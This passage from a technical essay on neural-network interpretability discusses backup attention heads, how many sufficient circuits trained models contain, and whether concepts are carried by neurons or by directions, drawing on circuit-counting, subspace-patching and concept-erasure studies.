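Release and normalisation are not evidence of extra copies of a content. Release can only restore what the suppressing heads were removing, and normalisation enlarges what remains. B is better evidence of redundancy, although it also includes components that only oppose the ablated heads less.

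### Looking for backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component in the intact model. For example, suppose the main component outputs m = x for a signal x, and the backup outputs max(0, x − m). The backup then always outputs 0, as a component that does nothing would, and ablating either one alone has no effect. The two behave differently only when the main component is ablated.

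Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main heads, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. They tested it on the indirect-object circuit, with the three name movers as the main set. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40 percent, so the result depended on which heads were missing. Adding the heads the method found to an incomplete circuit reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. The method requires researchers to know the main components first.

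Some contents may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the circuit that handles animacy, roughly whether something is a living being. In four models, researchers removed the circuit they had found and repeated the search on what was left. The second search found circuits with almost no faithfulness. This does not rule out a backup spread over many connections, or one that a different search would find.

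### Is a dormant backup part of the representation?

Chalmers left lesions out of his definition because a lesion can change the brain's architecture and so move the correlate. Ablating the name movers is a lesion in this sense. On his view, the backups' importance after the ablation shows where the damaged model carries the right name, but the intact model may have carried it elsewhere. The findings on normalisation and zero ablation support his caution, since part of the response to an ablation can be a by-product of activations that the network never normally has.

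One reply is that a backup component's disposition to take over is itself part of how a system represents something. The backups' abilities depend on weights that the intact model already has, so ablation doesn't add them. A model with backups also differs from one without them in a way that matters for the content, because it will still output "Mary" after damage that would make the other model fail.

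Rushing and Nanda provide some evidence for this reply. On more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes move names without any ablation. They also start to move names when researchers give them the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read. The ability is therefore part of the model's normal behavior, and a wider range of inputs can reveal it without ablation.

But being able to carry a content is different from carrying it now. A hospital's emergency generator makes the lights more reliable, but it does not power them while the mains supply is working. A completely dormant head has the same output whether the right name is "Mary" or "John", so its state is not sufficient for either content in normal runs, and Chalmers's definition excludes it without any special rule about lesions. Using his later distinction between occurrent judgements and dispositional beliefs, we can say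 that the backup is part of what the model is disposed to represent, but not part of its representation of "Mary" in this run.

The documented backups are less clear-cut because they are not completely dormant. Before any ablation, four of them already copied names much as the name movers do, and some made a small contribution to the answer. If the output of such a head always indicates the right name, the head is a sufficient system even in normal runs. It may also meet the stricter requirement of a causal role, although its effect is small.

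Researchers can usually tell which name the model is about to choose by reading the three name movers, but stopping the model from retrieving the name also requires disabling the backups. They can find out whether any backups remain only by testing the model after the first ablation.

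## How many sufficient circuits trained networks contain

The majority and XOR networks have several minimal sufficient sets because their connections were set by hand. Networks that learn their weights from data also have many sufficient circuits. Researchers have counted them exhaustively in very small networks and sampled them in language models. Interpreting the counts is harder, because two circuits may differ only in idle parts or may imply quite different computations.

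### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether interpretability researchers' criteria ever single out one explanation. They borrow a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In their usage, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria.

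They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every set of units and connections that contains a path from input to output. They tested each circuit by deleting everything outside it and running it on its own. In one trained network, 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

They then went layer by layer, looking for a logic gate that fits each unit's activations. Many units fit more than one gate. Suppose a unit outputs 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 3 if both are. If we treat 1 and 3 as "on", the unit computes OR, but if we treat only 3 as "on", it computes AND. The interpretations of later units have to be consistent with this choice. Even with this constraint, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500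 explanations of one small network.

Only the 85 circuits bear on redundancy, because when one circuit has many interpretations, its vehicles are settled and only their contents are in doubt. But 85 is not a count of minimal sufficient systems, because Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that passed, including any that contain a smaller one that also passes. In the majority network, for example, 32 of the 64 sets of units are sufficient in the single-run test, but only ten are minimal. The unread unit Z alone doubles the number of sufficient sets.

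Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that correspond to its intermediate variables. A group of units matches a variable if patching the group's activations from one input into another always has the same effect on the output as changing the variable has on the algorithm's answer. They tested two XOR algorithms on the same network and found 159 matches, with perfect matches for both algorithms.

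No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the researchers tested only circuits that leave out more than 30 percent of the network.

Training networks on several tasks at once lowered the number of explanations. In networks with three units per hidden layer, trained on one to six logic gates, the number fell significantly up to four gates and did not change reliably after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so we cannot extrapolate the growth with network size to them. But a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained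 to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Choosing the smallest circuit does not always give a unique answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which either of two units, A or B, is sufficient, much like the any-of-two transformer that Conmy and colleagues built. No rule that treats the two units alike can choose between the circuits {A} and {B}. Only {A, B} also predicts what happens when an experimenter sets the value of one unit, so adding such interventions to the test makes the explanation unique.

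### All subsets of twelve neurons

A language model has too many sets of neurons to test them all. In a study of models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz therefore selected 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets of them.

In the experiment on capital cities, the neurons appeared to matter under zero ablation, but not when their activations were replaced with those from other questions. Under zero ablation, the group also looked highly redundant. Yavuz counted a subset as effective if it had at least half the effect of the whole group, and found between 15 and 306 minimal effective subsets per question. For 8 of the 10 questions, two of these subsets had no neuron in common. A researcher who relied on zero ablation might conclude that the model has many vehicles for "the capital is Paris", even though there is no evidence that these neurons carry that content.

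The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The main character is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz patched in the neurons' activations from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Patching the selected neurons usually had this effect, and patching only some of them was often enough, while patching twelve random neurons never worked.

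| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Smallest subset that did so | Of those questions, number with two non-overlapping subsets that did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Whether two such subsets exist depends partly on how far ahead the right answer was. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so suppose that each of the 12 reduces the lead by 1. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons change the answer, which gives 220 minimal subsets, many pairs of which share no neurons. If the lead is 7.5, changing the answer takes eight neurons, which gives 495 minimal subsets, but any two of them share at least four neurons.

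Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model's lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. A model with a small lead may therefore appear to have more vehicles simply because less is needed to change its answer. This part of the analysis is exploratory, since Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for the first model.

The experiment also doesn't show that each subset represents Simba. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the scores of the first word and did not check what the model would go on to write. Patching the 12 neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question typically reduced the lead by 85 to 92 percent, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supporting "Simba". The group was still somewhat specific, since the same neurons reduced the lead in another two-step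 question by only 9 to 18 percent when patched with activations from that question's intermediate question.

### Circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues had found their 26 heads. Their search switches about 32,500 edges on or off, and the edges switched off carry zeros. The search favors circuits that choose the right name, have few edges, and leave behind a remainder that cannot do the task. After finding one circuit, they run the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

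Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges found in at least one of them. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmark tests, pairs of circuits with accuracies between 91 and 100 percent overlapped by 5 to 11 percent.

The overlap almost disappeared when Chen and colleagues collected 20 circuits for the indirect-object task. The circuits averaged about 930 edges each, and only 11 edges were in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism for the searches to converge on. But when they ran only those 11 edges, accuracy was still above 90 percent. Most of the edges in each circuit must therefore contribute little to the choice between the two names, and the percentage of shared edges greatly understates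 how similar the circuits are in function.

The number of sufficient circuits also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the two least similar circuits shared 6.4 percent of their edges when circuits only had to get the task right, and 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

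### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges for the smallest set that could still do the task. They found a chain of three edges, from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to one attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. This circuit alone chose the right name 86.7 percent of the time.

It is surprising that such a small circuit is enough. The edges that normally determine where the head attends carry zeros, so the head attends equally to every token so far. It can respond to which words occur and how often, but it cannot attend to one more than another. In this task the wrong name occurs twice and the right name once. The head is also one of Wang and colleagues' two negative name movers, so the most likely explanation is that the circuit lowers the wrong name's score twice as much as the right name's, leaving the right name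 with the higher score.

Chen and colleagues then removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model.

| Edges removed from the whole model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8 to 99.9% |
| any two | 31.3 to 31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

The three-edge circuit needs all of its edges, because they form the only path from the input to the output. If 86.7 percent is good enough, the circuit is a minimal sufficient system in Chalmers's sense, even though the whole model can do without any one of those edges.

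Removing two edges drops the model's accuracy below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so what remains favours the wrong name. The three edges together seem essential only when one circuit must handle both word orders in the prompts, which begin either "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using any of the three, it failed to find a circuit with more than 80 percent accuracy on the combined task. It did find good circuits without them once the two word orders were treated as separate tasks. As in the majority network, a narrower range of cases allows more sufficient sets.

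### Why there might always be many

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that several circuits with little overlap should exist for a given task. It has four steps:

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores on each prompt, so that the effect of a circuit is the sum of the effects of its edges.
2. Round these sums to a chosen precision. If there are more circuits of a given size than possible rounded sums, at least two circuits must have the same one.
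3. If the model's preferred word is far enough ahead, the small difference between two such circuits does not change the prediction.
4. If there are enough circuits for each rounded sum, some pair with the same sum has few edges in common.

The assumption in step 1 leaves out the rescaling of the residual stream and the nonlinear responses of MLPs. In addition, the counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other. The theorem assumes that each also agrees with the whole model.

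The counting argument also guarantees less than it seems to, because the number of possible sums grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof uses one edge for each head and each MLP, which gives GPT-2 Small 156 edges and fewer than 10⁴⁶ circuits of any one size. If each output score can take ten distinguishable values, a test with one score on each of 46 prompts has 10⁴⁶ possible results. That is more than the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees a match. The experiments use 32,500 finer edges, which allow vastly more circuits, so the guarantee holds for more prompts. The argument makes it plausible that networks contain multiple sufficient circuits, but the evidence comes from the searches.

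### Seventy-five circuits for copying

While Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that differ, Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that happen to differ also work differently. They used the copying task, in which a model should continue a repeated sequence, and divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency in the training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They ran the automated search ACDC three times on each condition, with fresh samples of words, in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

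In the table below, overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The strict core is the set of edges that the search selected in all five conditions.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy of the strict core, relative to the full circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 79.5% | 76.3% | 71% |
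| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 67% |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 53% |
| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 14% |

Circuits for the same frequency band differed almost as much as circuits for rare and common words did. Of the edges that appeared in only one band, about nine in ten appeared in only one of the three runs. A large difference between one circuit for rare words and one for common words is therefore not enough to show that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

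Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for different mechanisms more directly. They added the edges that the search had selected for only one band to the strict core, then measured the gain in accuracy on every band. The gain on the other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the band the edges came from, so edges selected only for rare words helped nearly as much with common words. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance. When the internal state from one run was inserted into another, these larger models gave the answer belonging to the inserted state at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the two runs used the same band.

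The strict core does poorly in the largest model because the search chooses different routes on different occasions, and few edges belong to all of them. The looser test, which keeps every outgoing edge, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, but it hides this variation because it restores the missing routes without identifying which ones they are.

To check that the tests could detect different mechanisms when they exist, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules as a positive control. If a prompt began with one cue, the model had to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query. If it began with the other, the model had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on later-layer attention heads and the memorised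 answers on later-layer MLPs.

The same procedure separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent and worked almost perfectly on each other's test data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 percent, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The control is much simpler than a pretrained language model, so the tests might still miss subtler differences. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results like those for copying, but the researchers did not repeat the swaps of internal states there.

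### The method and the parts

Mahale (2026) asked in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation of a model under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Mahale searched for circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, varying seven choices that analysts have to make, including the type of ablation, the measure of success and the permitted loss. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent. About 48 percent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 percent mainly in late ones.

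Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable either. Their behaviour agreed at 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This need not contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, because the two studies varied different things. The 75 copying circuits all came from one search method with one measure of success. More than half of Mahale's were found by measuring how much the output changes when the circuit is removed, and only 877 by measuring sufficiency. A circuit whose removal changes the output need not reproduce the behaviour by itself, so we shouldn't expect the two kinds to behave alike.

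Even when Mahale compared only circuits selected by the same measure of success, 59 percent of pairs led to different statements about the model. Differences in circuit size explained part of this, but among circuits of equal size, 27 percent of pairs still differed on whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers. These figures come from one model and one task.

The choice of parts also affects whether a model seems to have one stable circuit for a task or a different one for nearly every example. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. They then measured how much of each circuit consisted of parts that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6 percent when the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, and 3.9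 percent when they were single neurons.

The stability of the coarser circuits is less informative than it looks, because all the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. As a result, ablating one task's circuit reduced accuracy on a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit. Li and Subramani also found that two search methods gave circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 23 percent, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 percent.

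### Rival explanations or samples of one mechanism

Two sufficient circuits are rivals if they imply different accounts of how the network works, and samples of one mechanism if each is a selection from the same redundant structure. In the majority network, units 1, 2 and 3 form one circuit and units 3, 4 and 5 form another. Both are sufficient because the output is the majority value, so they are samples of one mechanism rather than rivals. An explanation that reports only one of them is incomplete but not false.

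The three-edge circuit and the 26-head circuit for the indirect-object task are rivals in this sense. The 26-head circuit finds the right name by attending to it selectively, which the three-edge circuit cannot do. They agree on ordinary prompts because the right name is also the less frequent one. They should disagree on a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary waved and John gave a drink to", where both names occur twice. The evidence that name movers are mostly responsible for the intact model's answer favours the 26-head account. The three-edge circuit shows what some of the model's parts can do in isolation, but they may do something different when the rest of the model is running.

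The copying circuits look much more like samples. Edges selected for one kind of word also help with the others, and the circuits rely on largely the same core. Bayat Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons why such circuits differ. The search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may be equally good, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their results support the first two explanations but don't settle whether the model contains independent pathways.

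There is some evidence against fully independent pathways. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 copying circuits and to less than half a percent for the other six. If a second complete pathway had existed outside the circuit, the model should still have been able to copy. When either of the two large circuits that Chen and colleagues found was removed, the rest of the network scored about 46 percent, slightly below guessing. But their search favored circuits whose removal caused such failures, so it would have passed over a circuit that left a complete duplicate behind.

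Chen and colleagues distinguish their alternative circuits from the backups that take over during self-repair, arguing that the alternatives are already active in normal operation. But they tested each circuit with more than 95 percent of the edges set to zero. This shows that each circuit can do the task without the rest of the network, but not that the intact model uses each one as a separate route.

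Méloux and colleagues question whether we need a unique explanation. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Researchers could similarly accept any circuit that lets them predict or control a model. The comparison works only if the alternative circuits are interchangeable for everything we might want to do. Two copying circuits can predict the same next token but differ in which edges must be cut to stop the model from copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that showing independent pathways would require targeted ablation of several circuits together, which they did not do.

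## When the representation is a direction and not a set of neurons

A minimal sufficient system has no sufficient proper part, so anyone applying the definition has to say what the parts are. Researchers who count circuits choose units, heads or edges, and their counts vary with the choice. The choice is harder when contents are represented as directions. A layer of 1,000 units has finitely many sets of units but infinitely many directions, and we can describe its state with any rotated set of axes. Rotating the axes doesn't change the layer's activations or output, but it can change how many copies of a content the layer appears to hold.

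### Two units with the same activation

Suppose a layer has two units whose activations, h₁ and h₂, both equal x, where x is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. If we treat the units as the parts, each is sufficient for x, so there are two minimal sufficient systems. If we instead rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates become (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The first is always √2·x and the second is always 0, so there is now one minimal sufficient system and no redundancy. Most other rotations give two copies of x again, but of unequal strength.

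If two neurons both have activation x, a probe that reads the direction (a, b) calculates ax + bx = (a + b)x, so it can recover x from any direction whose components do not sum to zero. Each of these directions is minimal, because the only smaller subspace of a line through the origin is the origin. Requiring that no proper part be sufficient therefore rules out none of them.

Patching is more selective. To patch along a direction v of length 1, we take the state (x, x) from one run and (x′, x′) from another, and replace only the part of the first state that lies along v:

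new state = (x, x) + (x′ − x)(v₁ + v₂)(v₁, v₂)

The effect depends on how the next layer reads the two units. The table shows what fraction of the difference x′ − x reaches the output.

| Direction patched | Reader averages the units | Reader uses only unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| unit 1, (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| unit 2, (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| sum, (1, 1)/√2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| difference, (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | 0 |
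| halfway between unit 1 and sum, (0.92, 0.38) | 0.85 | 1.21 |

If the reader averages the units, only the sum direction transfers x in full, though nearby directions come close. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) transfers 98 percent. If the reader uses only unit 1, two directions transfer x in full, unit 1 and the sum direction. The state varies along the sum direction, so patching it replaces the whole state, including the copy in unit 2 that the reader doesn't use.

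If the two units can take any values independently, there is again only one direction that determines the output. It is (1, 1)/√2 for the averaging reader and (1, 0) for the reader of unit 1. The uniqueness proof for sets of units also works for subspaces. If changes orthogonal to a subspace S never affect the output, and neither do changes orthogonal to a subspace T, then no combination of these changes affects it either, so the overlap of S and T is sufficient by itself.

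### Learning the axes

There is some reason to treat units as the natural parts of an MLP, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately and a rotated set of axes would not play the same role. The residual stream has no such step, so we could rotate it and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it with almost no effect on the output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses about where networks encode information, which are individual units, linear subspaces, and arbitrary curved regions that only a nonlinear function can pick out. It describes most of the evidence for the first as indirect, such as a few units with unusually large activations. The linear hypothesis has guided much of the work on language models, and *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes it as a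 recurring observation that concepts often behave approximately like directions.

If a content lies along a direction, researchers have to find that direction. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, finds it by training. For example, the proposed algorithm might have one variable, whether the subject is singular or plural, and the two inputs might be "The manager" and "The managers".

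1. Researchers work out what the algorithm would answer for "The manager" if the variable had its value from "The managers". Here the answer is "are".
2. They run the network on both inputs and rotate the two states at the chosen layer with the same matrix.
3. They copy the first k coordinates of the plural state into the singular one, rotate the result back, and let the network finish.
4. They adjust the rotation to make "are" more probable, and repeat this with many pairs of inputs.

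Interchange intervention accuracy, the score for this production test with learned parts, is the fraction of new pairs for which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer.

In the 2023 experiments, the search found perfect alignments for whether two things are equal and for whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". The subspace for entailment could be divided into smaller subspaces for the identity of the words, but the subspace for equality could not. A subspace can therefore represent one thing while its parts represent others.

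The original method left researchers to find the number of coordinates, k, by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this with a version that learns both the rotation and how many coordinates to copy. In both versions, minimality is measured by dimension, so researchers look for the fewest coordinates that work well enough.

### A part that does more than the whole

Distributed alignment search is still in use, but its scores need more care than they have often received. In the two-unit example, the halfway direction transferred 1.21 times the difference between the two runs, more than replacing the whole state would. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain such results in *Whose Effect Is It?*. When the changes are small enough for the network to respond roughly linearly, the effects of patching parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole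 state. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the example, the direction at right angles to the halfway one contributes −0.21.

The size of the possible excess depends on the angle θ between the direction in which the state changes and the direction that the output reads:

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

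In the two-unit layer with one unit read, θ is 45 degrees and the ratio is 1.21. At 80 degrees the ratio would be 3.4. Training usually rewards larger effects without limit, so the search moves towards this maximum, even though the direction there isolates the content no better.

The excess is common in practice. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the median score for distributed alignment search is two to three times the score for patching the whole state. In a task about the languages of cities, patching a learned direction in a 3-billion-parameter model changed the output more than replacing the entire input did, on all 100 test pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the effect of replacing the input instead of maximising the direction's own effect, and most of the excess at the last state before the output disappeared across fourteen models.

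The problem also affects claims about location. At some places in the network, patching along the directions found by the usual training had a clear effect, even though patching the whole state had no significant effect. Patching along these directions worked mostly by changing what later attention heads attended to. A researcher who looked only at the learned scores would have located the content in places where the network does not carry it in any way that affects the answer.

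### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a patch along one direction can succeed without locating anything the network uses. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Unit 1 does not affect the output. Unit 2 could affect it but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only unit 3 carries x to the output.

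Suppose we patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the unread unit with the dormant one. With x = 1 in the original run and 5 in the other, the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched unit 3. The patch takes information about x from the unread unit and changes the output through the dormant unit, although the network never connects the two. The combined direction also passes a preservation test. Because the network is linear and this patch produces the full change in output, patching the rest of the state leaves the output at 1. Both this direction and unit 3 are one-dimensional, so minimality does not favour either.

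The researchers looked for the same pattern in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small. The signal that guides the name movers mostly records whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0) lies between the heads that send this signal and the name movers, and contributes little to the task. The researchers trained one direction in that MLP and one in the residual stream, then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. In the table, 100 percent means that the patch eliminated the right name's lead over the wrong one.

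| What they patched | Loss of the right name's lead | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| same direction without its unread component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| same direction without its unread component | 127.5% | 63.1% |

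An MLP in this model has 3,072 units but writes to only 768 channels, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on later components. The learned MLP direction depended heavily on those dimensions. In the residual stream, every direction affects some later component, so Makelov and colleagues could only use an approximate test, which counted a direction as unread if the three name movers do not use it. For the same reason, the unique subspace that determines the output across all settings is probably the entire stream, so finding it would not locate the representation.

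Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts. Patching one direction in an MLP of GPT-2 XL, from a run on "The Colosseum is in" to one on "The Eiffel Tower is in", could change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", although patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, the weight edits of Meng and colleagues are almost equivalent to interventions along a single direction. These interventions stopped working when they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. This helps to explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had not located them, since an edit can activate a dormant route through an MLP whether or not the fact was stored there.

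### The reply, and what the test can separate

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the states a network produces will usually vary partly in directions that later layers do not read, so a genuine representation can have an unread component. The two-unit layer with only one unit read is an example, because its state varies along (1, 1)/√2.

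To show that the test can go wrong, they apply it to unit 3 of the three-unit network, the direction that both sides accept. Its component in the direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 looks illusory. But Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a patch along the whole line that the remaining component spans, which gives 5. The test still fails in this network, because the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when patched along the whole line, and with the shortened vectors it gives 2.6, more than unit 3. The network has only one output, so removing the component that doesn't affect the output leaves every direction on the same line, and the test cannot tell them apart. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 channels, which gives the test more room to distinguish directions.

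Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP direction switched the answer in about 4 percent of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything, whereas their own search in the residual stream reached 70 percent. The right name can lose much of its lead without the answer changing. If its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves, but the model still chooses it. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the lead is a lot for a single component, since three such components would reverse the answer. The criticism of the experiment on facts is harder to answer, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and may not work for any others.

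A deeper disagreement is about what counts as a part of the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the three-unit layer can make the combined direction take the role of unit 3. They also concede that the MLP in GPT-2 might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel each other. They think this is unlikely because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, and because circuits for particular tasks usually leave out most components. They treat the boundaries of heads and MLPs as meaningful because the two kinds of component do different work.

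The result with random weights is the best evidence in this exchange. If a learned direction works just as well in an MLP that has learned nothing, its success cannot show that the trained MLP carries the content. The comparison with the whole state supports the same conclusion. In the MLP, the learned direction removed 46.7 percent of the lead, while the whole state removed none. In the residual stream, the direction removed 140.7 percent and the whole state 123.6 percent, so the network's own state can produce most of the direction's effect. This comparison also has limits, since in the three-unit network the combined direction, unit 3 and the whole state all have the same effect.

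Wu and colleagues also found that examining components separately can miss a representation. In layer 8, no single head's output gave a usable direction for the position of the repeated name. Two heads identified in earlier work reached less than 20 percent together, but a direction across the layer's whole attention output reached 48 percent. A researcher who considered only single heads would have concluded that this layer's heads did not represent the position.

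### Counting directions by erasing them

Another way to estimate how many directions carry a concept is to remove them until no linear probe can recover it. In iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020, researchers train a linear probe for a property such as whether the subject is plural, delete the component of every state that the probe uses, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until the probes do no better than guessing, and the number of rounds is a rough count of the directions. Amnesic probing, from 2021, also tests whether the model uses the property. Researchers let the model continue from the erased states and check whether its predictions get worse. Harding's ablation test is based on the same idea.

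The number of rounds depends on the probes as well as on the network. If the first probe in the two-unit layer reads the sum direction, deleting that direction leaves (0, 0), and one round is enough. If the probe reads unit 1, deletion leaves (0, x), and the next probe finds the copy in unit 2, so the same layer seems to carry number in two directions.

Later methods replaced the rounds with a single optimisation. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes R-LACE, from 2022, as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and an eraser that may delete only a limited number of directions. *LEACE* (2023) solved the linear problem with a formula that makes the covariance between the states and the concept zero while changing the states as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, zero covariance means that the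 average state is the same for both groups.

The covariance between a state and a yes-or-no label is a single vector, so deleting one suitable direction always removes it. By this measure, singular versus plural never takes more than one direction, and a label with three values, such as masculine, feminine and neuter, never takes more than two. These limits depend only on the number of label values, so they hold for every network and cannot measure redundancy. In the two-unit layer, the method deletes both copies at once and treats them as one vehicle.

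The guarantee also covers only linear probes. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for every singular subject, and either 1 or −1, equally often, for plural ones. The average is 0 in both groups, so the covariance is already zero and the formula doesn't change the unit. But an MLP can easily calculate the activation's distance from 0, which distinguishes singular from plural. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main eraser, but tests the erased states with nonlinear predictors because these may still recover the concept.

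A steering vector is a direction that researchers use to push a model's behaviour one way or another. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, for a yes-or-no concept and suitably standardised states, deleting the concept with a steering vector is a special case of the erasure method LEACE. The deleted direction is then the one along which the average states with and without the concept differ. This choice of direction doesn't depend on what later layers read.

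### Sparse autoencoders and the search for a standard list

Researchers could avoid choosing axes themselves if every layer had a standard list of features, and many hoped that sparse autoencoders would supply one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, usually many more than the layer has units, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Each direction, called a latent, would then be a natural part. In the two-unit layer, a sparse autoencoder would do best with a single latent for (1, 1)/√2, because with a separate latent for each unit it would need two latents to rebuild the same activation.

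Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the lists are complete and whether their entries are atomic. To test completeness, they moved latents between autoencoders of different sizes, a technique called stitching, and found that the smaller ones missed information that larger ones had captured. To test whether the entries were atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had learned. Many latents broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller autoencoder. For example, a direction for "Paris" might be a sum of directions for "capital city" and "France".

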